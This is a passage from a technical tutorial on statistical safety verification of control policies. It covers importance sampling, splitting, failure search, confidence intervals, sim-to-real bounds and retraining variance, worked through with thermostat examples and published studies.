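For rare violations, the error matters in proportion to q. An error of 0.01 is small for a satisfaction probability of 0.95 but useless for a violation probability of 0.00001. Like the pass rate, the share of failures in n runs has standard deviation √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing by q gives the relative error,

√((1 − q)/(nq)) ≈ 1/√(nq).

A relative error of 10% needs about 100 failures, and the expected number of failures in n runs is nq. At q = 0.00001, that means 10 million runs, or 116 days on one processor if each run takes a second. The 10% is one standard error, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 20% either side of the estimate.

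### Changing the disturbances

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Take a better thermostat that moves from the edge of the band to the outside with probability 0.000002 instead of 0.01. Starting from the centre, it leaves the band within 50 steps with probability 0.0000109. The tester simulates it with a much higher exit probability and gives every transition a weight, the true probability divided by the simulated one:

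| Transition from E | True probability | Simulated probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| to C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| to E | 0.199998 | 0.18 | 1.111 |
| to O | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The transitions from C don't change, so their weight is 1. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its transitions. For example, the run C, E, E, C, E, O has weight 1.111 × 0.0001 = 0.000111. A failing run scores its weight, a passing run scores 0, and the average score estimates q. This is right on average because each failing run contributes

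simulated probability × (true probability / simulated probability) = true probability.

About one simulated run in ten now fails, and 900 runs give a relative error of 10%. Plain simulation would need 9.2 million.

The same method works for a neural network that the tester can't analyse. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that if only the distribution of the disturbances changes, the probabilities for the policy and the physics cancel in the weight. The weight is then the product, over all steps, of each disturbance's true probability density divided by the density used in the simulation.

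When the randomness comes from the policy, the tester can change the policy's action probabilities instead. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by altering the weights of the model that chooses the actions. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, with events as rare as one in a billion, but not on a physical controller.

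### A missed way to fail

The simulated distribution must allow every failure that can really happen. In practice it must also make each important kind of failure reasonably common, or the estimate will usually be too small.

Suppose half of the better thermostat's failures come from draughts and half from sunshine, and the tester makes only the draughts more common. The probability of seeing a failure from sunshine in 900 runs is about 0.005. If none occurs, the estimate is about 0.0000054, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 10%. If one does occur, its weight is about 1, and the estimate is some 100 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but nearly every test underestimates the probability of failure.

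Delecki and colleagues found this error in an experiment with a pendulum that could fall to either side. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low and varied little between ten trials, so repeating the test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Their own method, which learns a separate distribution of disturbances for each state, found both directions.

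The comparison covered four systems with violation probabilities between 0.00002 and 0.00007, using 50,000 runs per trial. None of the controllers is described as trained by reinforcement learning. The new method's average error was between 6% and 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for plain simulation. These errors were measured against reference values estimated from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, that many runs gives about 196 failures, so the reference value itself has a relative error of 7%. The new method's reported 6% error on the pendulum is therefore too small to measure reliably.

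### A walking robot

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a policy that was trained by reinforcement learning and controls a simulated four-legged robot. The robot must reach the end of a terrain within 30 steps without falling, colliding or getting stuck.

At each step, the simulator can place a bump or hollow near the robot, with 10,000 possible combinations of position, radius and height. A small network trained on earlier successes and failures scores the risk of each combination. If the highest score is above 0.3, the simulator samples riskier combinations more often but still samples uniformly 1% of the time. Otherwise, all combinations are equally likely.

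The estimated violation probability was 0.000358, based on 119,990 weighted runs of the altered simulation. The same number of plain runs would have produced about 43 failures. The altered simulation produced at least 681, and plain simulation would have needed about 1.9 million runs to produce that many. Unequal weights reduce this gain, because a few heavily weighted failures can dominate the estimate.

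They then added a second policy, trained on risky terrain, and estimated a violation probability of 0.000147 for the combined controller. They used the same risk network to select the training data, the policy that acts at each moment, and the test terrain. If the network fails to detect some kind of failure, training is unlikely to correct it and the test is unlikely to include it.

### Intervals for weighted runs

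Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, point out that binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson don't apply to weighted runs, because the scores are no longer just 0 or 1. A normal interval around the average score is possible but only approximate.

He and colleagues use the bootstrap, in which a program draws many new sets of runs from the recorded ones, with repetition, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting estimates as the interval. They also tested an imitation-trained robot arm in 50 physical trials, but the weights were so unequal that the effective sample size was about 12. The 95% interval for the arm's failure probability was 6.2% to 16.7%. Like the normal interval, the bootstrap interval doesn't account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the test, so in the sunshine example both would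 usually exclude the true value.

As for any average, a sound upper limit requires a cap on the scores. Dietrich and colleagues get one by drawing part of the runs from the unchanged distribution. If half of them come from it, no weight can exceed 2. With n runs, average score Z̄, sample variance V and highest possible score W, the limit

Z̄ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

holds with confidence 1 − β. On a cruise-control example, its distance from the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain simulation.

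With very few failures, however, this limit can be worse than the one from plain simulation. For W = 2 and 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 17/n, and plain simulation gives a smaller limit than that when ten or fewer runs fail.

In the better thermostat, a failing run can stay at the edge for at most 48 transitions, so its score is at most 0.0001 × 1.111⁴⁸, or about 0.016. With this tighter cap as W, 100,000 runs typically give a sound upper limit of about 0.0000125. Plain simulation would need about 11 million runs to get as close to the true value of 0.0000109. The tester can calculate this cap only because the thermostat's transition probabilities are known.

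### Splitting a run into levels

Splitting saves runs that come close to failing and continues each one several times with new random numbers, without changing the distribution of the disturbances. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) dates the method to 1951 and cites its use on driving policies in 2019.

For an always property, the margin provides the levels. Suppose a room starts with a margin above 1 degree and can leave the band only gradually, one zone at a time:

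| Current margin | Moves outward | Stays | Moves inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.0 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | – |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.8 |

Let M be the lowest margin in a 50-step run. A run with M below 0 must also have M below 0.5 and below 1.0, so

q = P(M < 1.0) · P(M < 0.5 given M < 1.0) · P(M < 0 given M < 0.5).

The tester estimates the three factors in turn:

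1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the start. Suppose 26 of them fall below 1.0. Save the full state of each at the step where this first happens.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, and simulate only the steps that remain. Suppose 23 fall below 0.5. Save their states in the same way.
3. Start 1,000 runs from these 23 states. Suppose 25 leave the band.

The estimate is 0.026 × 0.023 × 0.025, or about 0.0000150. The exact answer is 0.0000145. If the restarted runs behave like independent ones, the relative error with 1,000 runs per level is about 35%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 36,000 runs in total. Plain simulation would need 6.9 million runs to reach the same 10%.

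*Model Checking as Control* (2015) notes that the estimate varies least when the levels have about equal probabilities. *SCARCE* (2026) describes 0.1 per level as a common choice. By the same calculation, estimating a probability of 0.00001 with a 10% error then takes five levels and about 22,500 runs, compared with 41,000 runs for three levels. A probability of one in a billion takes nine levels and about 73,000 runs, whereas plain simulation would need 100 billion.

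A tester may use a learned risk score to define the earlier levels, but the last level must be the violation itself, evaluated with the formula. The simulator must save and restore everything that affects the future, including the policy's memory and clock. If the only randomness is in the starting state, restarting a run from a saved state just repeats it. Subset simulation, a related method, instead makes small random changes to the starting states of the runs it keeps.

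For an eventually property, levels in time work better than levels based on the margin, because a run violates the property by staying outside the target region until the deadline. The cold room from the earlier sections is still outside the band after 60 steps with probability 0.8⁶⁰, or about 0.0000015. With levels at steps 20, 40 and 60, each factor is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115.

Splitting also needs failures to develop gradually, as when many small disturbances add up. It would hardly help with the better thermostat, which almost always reaches the edge within 50 steps and fails when a single very unlikely transition takes it past the edge. Importance sampling suits such sudden failures better.

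### How well splitting works in practice

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) tested both remedies on a simulated car changing lanes on a motorway. The controller plans with a model and was not trained by reinforcement learning, but it receives noisy positions of other vehicles that imitate the output of a neural-network detector. The requirements are four traffic rules written in signal temporal logic.

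Their program chooses the levels as it goes. It starts with 250 runs and discards the 25 with the highest margins. It replaces each of these with a copy of a remaining run, continued from the step where that run first fell below the new level. Each stage multiplies the estimate by 225/250, or 0.9, and the stages continue until the level reaches 0. They compared splitting with two forms of importance sampling, one with a fixed distribution of disturbances and one with a learned distribution:

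| Rule | 100,000 plain runs | Fixed | Learned | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.000000014 | 0.0000071 | 0.0088 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0.000000028 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0015 |
| Preserve traffic flow | 0.0036 | 0.000000020 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0047 |
| Don't pass traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

Importance sampling's estimates were far too small for every rule. The fixed distribution made the detector miss half of all obstacles, so most simulated failures probably involved many misses. That combination is so unlikely in reality that its weight is almost 0. With the learned distribution, failures on the traffic-flow rule became more frequent during learning while the estimate fell, which suggests that learning was concentrating the simulation on a few very unlikely failures.

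Splitting came much closer on the first three rules, but its estimate for the rarest was about seven times too high. The 100,000 plain runs contain only about five failures of that rule, but the upper end of their 95% interval, about 0.00012, is still well below the splitting estimate. The results also depended strongly on how many runs the program discarded per stage. With a poor choice, all the remaining runs could end up with the same margin, and the procedure could not continue.

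The results don't show how many runs splitting saves. Each stage restarts 25 runs, so reaching a probability of 0.002 takes about 59 stages, or about 1,700 runs counting the initial 250. Judging by the spread in the reported results, plain simulation with that many runs would have been about as precise on the first three rules. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that efficiency is hard to compare because splitting reuses parts of runs.

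*SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking temporal-logic properties, reports a clearer gain at a probability of 0.0000001, where splitting took 8.3 seconds and plain simulation took 4,200 seconds. But splitting ran on a GPU and plain simulation on a CPU, so some of the difference comes from the hardware.

An interval for splitting is harder to justify than one for plain runs. Many restarted runs share the same beginning, so a binomial interval for each level would ignore part of the variation. Splitting can also miss an entire type of failure. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the samples in subset simulation can become trapped in one region when there are several ways to fail. If warm rooms often come near the limit but seldom cross it, they may crowd out the few cold rooms that would have crossed.

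A tester can repeat the whole splitting procedure with new random numbers, say 20 times, and calculate a normal interval from the 20 estimates. This accounts for the shared beginnings. The interval is still approximate, and it can fail if most repetitions miss the same kind of failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that splitting converges to the right answer as the number of runs grows, but has no guaranteed error limit for any fixed number of runs.

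### Searching for failures

Falsification searches for a single run that violates the formula, often by choosing disturbances that lower the margin. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely violation. Both can find a fault long before plain simulation would, and the designer can replay the run to see what went wrong.

Such a search chooses disturbances to cause failures, so if 30 of its 100 runs fail, the violation probability isn't 30%. The probability of the most likely failure is only part of the total. For the better thermostat, the most likely failure is the run C, E, O, with probability 0.1 × 0.000002 = 0.0000002. The total violation probability is 54 times as high, because the room can leave at many different steps and by many paths. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove safety either. *Test Where Decisions Matter* makes this point about methods that select tests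 likely to fail, which it says lack a proper measure of what the tests have covered.

That paper proposes testing a policy at its most important decisions. Its program uses a model of the environment to calculate the highest safety probability still achievable after each possible action. A state ranks high if this probability differs greatly between its best and worst actions. The program looks up what the policy does in the highest-ranked states, fixes those choices in the model and recalculates the ranking. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the policy's safety probability by assuming first the best and then the worst possible behaviour in the states it hasn't yet tested. It can therefore classify some states as safe or unsafe without testing every decision. An optional shortcut tests only some states from each group of similar ones, but it can miss unsafe behaviour.

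A search for violations can also estimate their probability if the program records how likely it was to choose each disturbance and weights the results accordingly. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) does this with a search guided by a model of where failures are likely. Its estimate approaches the true probability as the number of samples grows.

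A tester can also use the failures from a search to design the importance sampling. If the search finds that both draughts and sunshine can push the room out of the band, the simulation should make both more common. The tester then holds the new distribution fixed and estimates q from fresh runs.

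## What the confidence interval leaves out

The thermostat's 1,000 runs support exactly one sentence:

*With 95% confidence, this policy, in this simulator, with starting states and disturbances from these distributions, satisfies this formula over this horizon with a probability between 0.932 and 0.961.*

The remaining 5% accounts only for random variation in the 1,000 runs. If one of the conditions changes, the true probability can be far outside the interval, and more runs under the old conditions won't reveal the change.

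### Starting states and disturbances

Suppose a heater has to bring a room into the target temperature band before a deadline. It always succeeds when the room starts above 12 degrees, which happens in 95% of runs, and always fails when the room starts colder. The satisfaction probability is 0.95, and 950 passes in 1,000 runs give a valid confidence interval of 0.935 to 0.963. That interval is for the average over all starting temperatures, so it doesn't show that the probability is 0 for a room that starts cold.

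A tester can fix this by dividing the starting states into regions and giving each region its own runs and interval, as in the Racetrack maps, where each cell of the track was a region. Suppose there are ten regions, and 100 runs in each produce no failures. If each region gets a tenth of the allowed 5% error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.005^(1/100), or 0.948, in all ten regions. The same 1,000 runs without regions would give a lower limit of 0.997, but only for the average, so the policy could still fail every time from 0.3% of the starting states. To show a probability of at least 0.99 in every region, the tester would need 528 runs per region without a failure.

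Regional results also remain useful when the mix of starting states changes. If w₁, w₂, … are the shares of runs that start in each region and p₁, p₂, … are the regional probabilities, the overall probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

If the share of cold starts rises from 5% to 20% in winter, the heater's probability of satisfying the property falls to 0.80, which the tester can calculate without new runs. But each region's result is still an average over the starts in that region.

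In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained a neural network by evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well over whole runs. Their program starts training on a small region of starting states. Once the policy passes a statistical test there, the program enlarges the region and trains again. The safety requirement is an always property that limits positions, angles and speeds. Passing the test takes 459 runs without a violation, which gives 99% confidence that the policy's violation probability is at most 1%.

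They compared their method with four versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor drone. These are the violation rates in simulation:

| Training method | Cart-pole, small region | Cart-pole, large region | Quadrotor, small region | Quadrotor, large region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
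| SAC with a stability reward | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC correcting a fixed controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |
| Evolution strategy with growing region | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every SAC policy did worse in the larger region. The paper doesn't specify whether the policies were the same in both regions or retrained for the larger one, so the change in starting states may not be the only cause.

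The large quadrotor region is 224 times the size of the small one, so the small region makes up only about 0.45% of it. A policy could crash from every start in the small region and still have a violation probability of 1% over the large one, which is why the separate result for the small region is important. A smaller region can easily make up such a tiny share when the state has many components. The quadrotor's state has twelve, so a region half as wide in every dimension contains only 1 in 4,096 of the uniformly chosen starts.

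The 99% confidence also applies to a single test, but the program tests again after every repair and every enlargement. As with repeated tests of checkpoints, the final policy needs a fresh test unless the program divides the allowed error among all the tests.

Disturbances raise the same problem as starting states. A controller may handle every ordinary wind but fail in every storm, so its average performance depends on how often the simulator produces storms. In *pacSTL*, a method for bounding margins from sampled runs, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the distributions of starting states and disturbances are the same in deployment as in the test. Their experiments keep them the same. A tester who doubts this assumption can treat calm and stormy weather as separate regions.

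### A longer horizon

Every run that stays in the band for 500 steps also stays there for the first 50, so the always property can't be more probable over 500 steps than over 50. The upper limit of 0.961 for 50 steps therefore still holds for 500, but the lower limit falls to 0. For an eventually property, the lower limit still holds and the upper limit rises to 1, because any run that meets the 50-step deadline also meets the 500-step one.

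A useful lower limit on the 500-step probability needs an assumption about what happens after step 50. The 500-step probability is the product of ten conditional probabilities, one for each block of 50 steps. If all ten equalled the first, the thermostat's probability would be 0.9476¹⁰, or 0.584. The exact value given earlier, 0.577, is slightly lower because some later blocks start at the edge of the band instead of the centre. Every block starts in one of these two zones. The worse zone has a 50-step probability of 0.937, so the 500-step probability is at least 0.937¹⁰, or 0.52.

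That argument works because the table of transition probabilities stays the same. Suppose instead that the temperature sensor's reading drifts above the true temperature by 0.005 degrees per step. After 50 steps the error is 0.25 degrees, and the test may show nothing unusual. By step 300 the error is 1.5 degrees, so a room that reads 20.5 degrees, the centre of the band, is really at 19, the lower limit. After 500 steps, a room with the same reading would be at 18. Multiplying the 50-step result would still give about 0.58, even though almost every long run would fail.

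If the requirement covers 500 steps, the simplest solution is to simulate all 500. This removes the need for the assumption, provided the simulator includes slow effects such as drift, wear and weather changes.

### From the simulator to the real system

Let P(A) be the probability that a simulated run belongs to some set A of runs, and Q(A) the probability that a real run does. The total variation distance d between simulator and reality is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| for any set A. The runs that satisfy the formula are one such set, so

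|p in the simulator − p in reality| ≤ d.

If d were known, the tester could subtract it from the lower end of the interval and add it to the upper end.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) gives d a more concrete meaning. If a single run is equally likely to come from the simulator or from reality, the best possible guesser who sees it identifies its source with probability 1/2 + d/2. So if a program guesses correctly 60% of the time, d is at least 0.2. But a program that guesses no better than chance doesn't show that d is small, because a better program might exist.

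Engineers usually know more about single steps than about whole runs. Suppose that, from every state, the probabilities for the next step differ by at most ε in total variation. We can then imagine drawing each simulated step together with a real one, so that the two agree with probability at least 1 − ε as long as they have agreed so far. After k steps, the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, and identical runs get the same verdict. This gives

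d ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε.

Bian and Abate prove a more general version, in which the two systems need only have matching states instead of identical ones. They also show that the bound is tight, so nobody can improve it from ε and k alone. It grows quickly with the horizon:

| Difference per step, ε | 50 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.632 |
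| 0.01 | 0.395 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |

*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) points out that no such bound exists without a time limit, because even an arbitrarily small ε can allow an undetected exit like the one in the earlier example.

The bound can also be far too large. Suppose that, in the real house, the room leaves the band from the edge with probability 0.02 instead of the simulator's 0.01 and stays at the edge with probability 0.18 instead of 0.19. Then ε is 0.01, and the bound on the difference in satisfaction probability over 50 steps is 0.395. The actual difference is 0.049, from 0.948 in the simulator to 0.899 in the house. The bound is larger because it allows for a mismatch at every step, but the room is at the edge only about one step in nine. Even so, the interval from 1,000 simulated runs, 0.932 to 0.961, excludes the real value.

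Another approach is to limit the difference in temperature instead of the difference in probability. Suppose one simulated step is wrong by at most g degrees, and the controlled room multiplies any existing difference by at most r per step. Under the same disturbances, the simulated and real temperatures then differ after k steps by at most

g · (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹).

With g = 0.02 and r = 0.9, the difference never exceeds 0.2 degrees, however long the run. Every simulated run with an always margin of at least 0.2 degrees would also have passed in the real room, so the tester can narrow the band by 0.2 degrees at each end and use the ordinary interval. After 50 steps, the difference can reach 1 degree with r = 1 and 23 degrees with r = 1.1. The approach therefore suits controllers that correct errors quickly.

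It needs a trustworthy value for g. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) uses a neural network to represent the gap, which may vary from state to state. It compares a mathematical model with a detailed simulator, so the result doesn't cover differences between the detailed simulator and reality. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap over the whole state space with a stated probability.

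The conformal bound on the next run's margin, from the survey by Lindemann and colleagues, can also allow for a mismatch between the simulator and reality. If the real distribution is within total variation distance d of the simulated one, the probability that the new run falls below any given margin is at most d higher than in the simulator. The tester can therefore use δ − d in place of δ when computing the bound. With 1,000 runs, δ = 0.05 and d = 0.03, the bound becomes the 20th-lowest margin instead of the 50th-lowest. If d is 0.05 or more, there is no useful bound.

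*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the same principle to predict failures while a system is running, and tests it on a simulated robot arm. The user only has to supply an upper limit on the distribution shift. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) compares robust and ordinary versions on shifted data, where only the robust version reached the target coverage of 0.8. Both methods still need real data, because simulated runs alone can't show how far the simulator is from reality.

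### Adding real trials

A tester who runs real trials doesn't need to know how accurate the simulator is. If 59 independent real runs all pass, the satisfaction probability in reality is at least 0.95 with 95% confidence. But 59 flights or houses may be expensive, and a single failure raises the required number of runs to 93.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, repeats each real trial in the simulator under matching conditions. If Yᵢ is the real score and fᵢ the simulated score of pair i, the estimate is

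average of all simulated scores + average of (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the pairs.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. For example, suppose a thermostat passes in 54 of 60 real rooms, in 57 of 60 simulated copies of those rooms, and in 948 of 1,000 other simulated rooms. The simulated average is 0.948, the correction is 54/60 − 57/60 = −0.05, and the estimate is 0.948 − 0.05 = 0.898.

This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, but it's more precise than real trials alone only if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well. Suppose that in four of the 60 pairs the thermostat passed only in simulation, and in one it passed only in reality. The differences Yᵢ − fᵢ then have variance 0.081, compared with 0.090 for the real scores alone, so even unlimited simulation would narrow the interval by only about 5%. For a controller that seldom fails, simulated and real outcomes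 must differ less often than the controller fails in reality. When real and simulated scores have equal variance, simulation helps only if their correlation is above 0.5.

SureSim was tested on robot arms that pick up objects, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. Each interval used 60 real trials and had 90% confidence. For the first policy, the correlation was 0.72, and 700 additional simulations reduced the average width from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same width. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%. When the second policy was restricted to three easier starting positions, the correlation was −0.05 and simulation did not help.

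These policies learned by imitation, but the method works for any score between 0 and 1, including pass or fail on a formula. The intervals are sound if the pairs and the extra simulations represent the same distribution of conditions. The experiment only approximated this. It used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated objects came from online collections that the researchers filtered for similar categories and shapes. If the online objects were easier to grasp, the estimate would be too high. The researchers checked coverage in a separate experiment in which a second simulator setting stood in for reality and the correlation was about 0.97.

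Policies that pass a statistical test in simulation can still fail elsewhere, as deployment tests by Curcio and colleagues show. After the first training stage, their policies had passed the statistical test for the small region. But one of the two cart-pole policies from that stage then failed to stabilise the pole, and both quadrotor policies failed to complete their course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer. The policies from the last stage succeeded in these tests and also flew the real drone, even with a large fan blowing at it. A conventional controller with a mathematical certificate failed in the fan test, so the problem isn't specific to statistical evidence.

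They conclude that a large verified region is essential for successful transfer, and propose its size as a measure of readiness. The evidence is suggestive, but the last-stage policies had also trained for longer and on harder cases, so region size may not be the cause. They also left the SAC policies out of the hardware tests because none had passed in simulation, so the tests can't show how well the simulated result predicts which policies work on hardware.

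### A changed policy

Designers often adjust a controller after testing it. If the changes are small and the policy chooses its actions at random, part of the old result can carry over to the new policy. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state multiplied, for each step, by

π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Changing the policy changes only the first factor. If the new policy never gives an action more than α times its old probability, each run of T steps becomes at most αᵀ times as likely. Adding up all the runs that violate the formula gives

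new violation probability ≤ αᵀ · old violation probability.

With a ratio of 1.01 over 100 steps, the bound is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the old violation probability. For the thermostat, the confidence interval's upper limit on the violation probability is 0.068. Changing the probability of a strong correction at the edge from 0.5 to 0.505 gives a ratio of 1.01, which raises the limit to about 0.11 over 50 steps. At a ratio of about 1.055, the limit reaches 1 and is useless. A thermostat that always picks the strong correction has a ratio of 2, so the bound is 2⁵⁰ times the old violation probability, even though this thermostat may be safer than the old one. If the old policy was deterministic, any change makes the ratio infinite.

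For rare violations, this bound is much tighter than the total variation bound. With a ratio of 1.01 per step over 100 steps, a violation probability of 0.00001 can rise to at most 0.000027. The total variation bound for the same change would allow it to rise by 0.63.

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) proved the bound in *SPoRt* and built a training method around it. At every step, their program compares the action probabilities of a new, faster policy with those of a tested base policy. If the ratio is too high, it uses the nearest permitted probabilities instead. The designer can therefore set the maximum violation probability before running the new policy. When actions are normally distributed, as is common, the permitted policy's actions must vary less than the base policy's, so the base policy has to act fairly randomly.

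They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an upper limit of 0.009 on its violation probability. To keep the horizon short, they let the vehicle choose actions only a tenth as often as usual and limited runs to 21 steps. They then tested each setting of α with 1,000 new runs:

| Maximum ratio α | Limit carried over from the base policy | Limit from 1,000 new runs |
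|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | about 0.025 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | about 0.025 |
| 1.25 | about 1 | about 0.025 |

The bound is very cautious at the higher ratios, but at the lowest ones it is better than the new test because it rests on ten times as many runs. By the formula, the limit from the base policy stays below 0.025 up to a ratio of about 1.05. For very small changes, reusing a large old test can therefore be better than running a small new one.

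Such small changes bring little benefit. At a ratio of 1.12, the vehicle reached the goal in 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0. At a ratio of 100, a new policy trained with the limit in place took about 12.0 steps, and the limit from new runs was still about 0.025. A policy trained without regard for the hazard took 11.3 steps but violated the requirement much more often. The theory gave no useful limit in either case, so new runs were needed to distinguish the two policies.

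The bound also covers changes in the starting states and in the environment. If no starting state becomes more than three times as common, the violation probability at most triples. In the real house, the room leaves the band from the edge twice as often as in the simulator. A failing run leaves the band only once, and none of its other transitions is more likely than in the simulator, so the run is at most twice as likely, whereas applying the ratio of 2 at every step would again give a useless factor of 2⁵⁰. The simulator's violation probability is 0.052, so the real one is at most 0.105, and its true value is 0.101. The test's upper limit of 0.068 on the simulator's violation probability implies a real satisfaction probability of at least 0.86, compared with 0.54 from total variation. To use this argument, the tester has to know which transitions the simulator gets wrong and by how much.

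### Other training sessions

The interval applies only to the trained policy that was tested, and retraining with a new seed produces a different one. This variation matters if the designer plans to retrain the controller for every building or claims that one training method is safer than another, but not if only the tested network will be used. Cloete and colleagues used the same base policy in both of their experiments, so their results are little evidence of how the method would work with another.

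To estimate the average satisfaction probability for a training method, the tester has to sample training sessions as well as runs. With m sessions and n runs of each resulting policy, the variance of the overall pass rate is

(variance of p between sessions)/m + (average of p(1 − p))/(mn).

More runs per policy reduce only the second term. Suppose that 80% of sessions produce a policy with p = 0.99 and the other 20% produce one with p = 0.75, so the average is 0.942. With ten sessions and 100 runs each, the standard error is 0.031. A tester who treated the 1,000 runs as independent would calculate 0.007 and report an interval about four times too narrow.

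If the tester runs each trained policy only once, the results are independent, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for the average probability that a policy trained by the method satisfies the property. Each pass or fail then requires a complete training session, so this is practical only when training takes little compute.

The average may also be the wrong figure, because a designer would rather know how often training produces a good policy. In the example, no policy has p = 0.942. The tester can run a threshold test on each session's policy and count the sessions that pass. If all ten sessions pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 74% of training sessions would produce a passing policy. The share of good policies may be slightly lower, because the test sometimes accepts a bad one. If it accepts a bad policy with probability at most 0.05, the share is at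 least (0.741 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 73%. Showing with the same confidence that at least 95% of sessions pass would take 59 sessions without a failure.

The sample has to include every training session, even the unsuccessful ones. If the tester leaves out sessions that "didn't converge", the estimate applies only to sessions that converge, which is fair only if the designer will use the same rule later. Keeping the best checkpoint is also part of the method, so the tester should select it the same way in every session.

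### The wrong formula

A controller that holds a room at 19.3 degrees always satisfies the property that the temperature stays between 19 and 22 degrees. That result is correct even if the person living there needs at least 20 degrees, and no statistical method can detect that the band is wrong. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues calls the idea of a system behaving "as desired" "fraught with ambiguity". Formal notation removes only part of that ambiguity. It specifies whether exactly 22 degrees counts, but not whether 22 was the right limit, whether the sensor is in the right part of the room or whether ten minutes is soon enough.

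A formula can also omit a requirement that everyone took for granted. A thermostat that swings the room between 19.1 and 21.9 degrees every few minutes satisfies the always property, but it makes the room uncomfortable and wears out the boiler. Looking at individual runs is a good way to find such omissions. The most useful are those that pass or fail by the smallest margins, because people who know the room can say whether they agree with the verdicts. They should also see a few ordinary passing runs, since the swinging thermostat may pass by an ample margin if the allowed band is slightly wider.

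When the designer corrects the formula, the tester can score the recorded runs again if they are long enough for the new formula. But a formula chosen after looking at the runs may fit them by luck, so the final claim needs new runs or a bound that covers many formulas at once.

Krasowski and colleagues provide such a bound. From 1,500 simulated flights of a quadrotor with a conventional controller, they calculate a tube, a set of permitted states for each time step. They then use another 1,500 flights to show, with near-certain confidence, that a new flight stays in the tube throughout with probability at least 0.909. Any formula that holds for every path through the tube is therefore satisfied with at least this probability, even if the designer chose it afterwards. Their example required the drone to climb above 0.85 metres within the first second and remain there, never exceed 1.5 metres,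 and avoid combining fast movement with fast rotation. The tube guaranteed a margin of at least 0.035. Scoring the flights directly for this one formula gave a better margin of 0.063, with a probability of at least 0.978. The tube gives a weaker guarantee, but it lets the designer change the formula without simulating more flights.

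## Bounds computed from a model, compared with simulation

The thermostat's confidence interval runs from 0.932 to 0.961 because 1,000 runs are only a sample. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the satisfaction probability of 0.9476 directly, by working backwards from the end of the horizon. For a neural network that controls a system with many or continuous states, this calculation takes much more work and often gives only an upper or lower bound on the probability.

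### Building the chain state by state

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker's program starts from one initial state and gets the network's action probabilities there. It adds every state that an action with nonzero probability can lead to, and repeats the process from each new state until no more appear. It combines the policy's probabilities with the environment's, as in the thermostat example in the first section, and the model checker Storm solves the resulting Markov chain.

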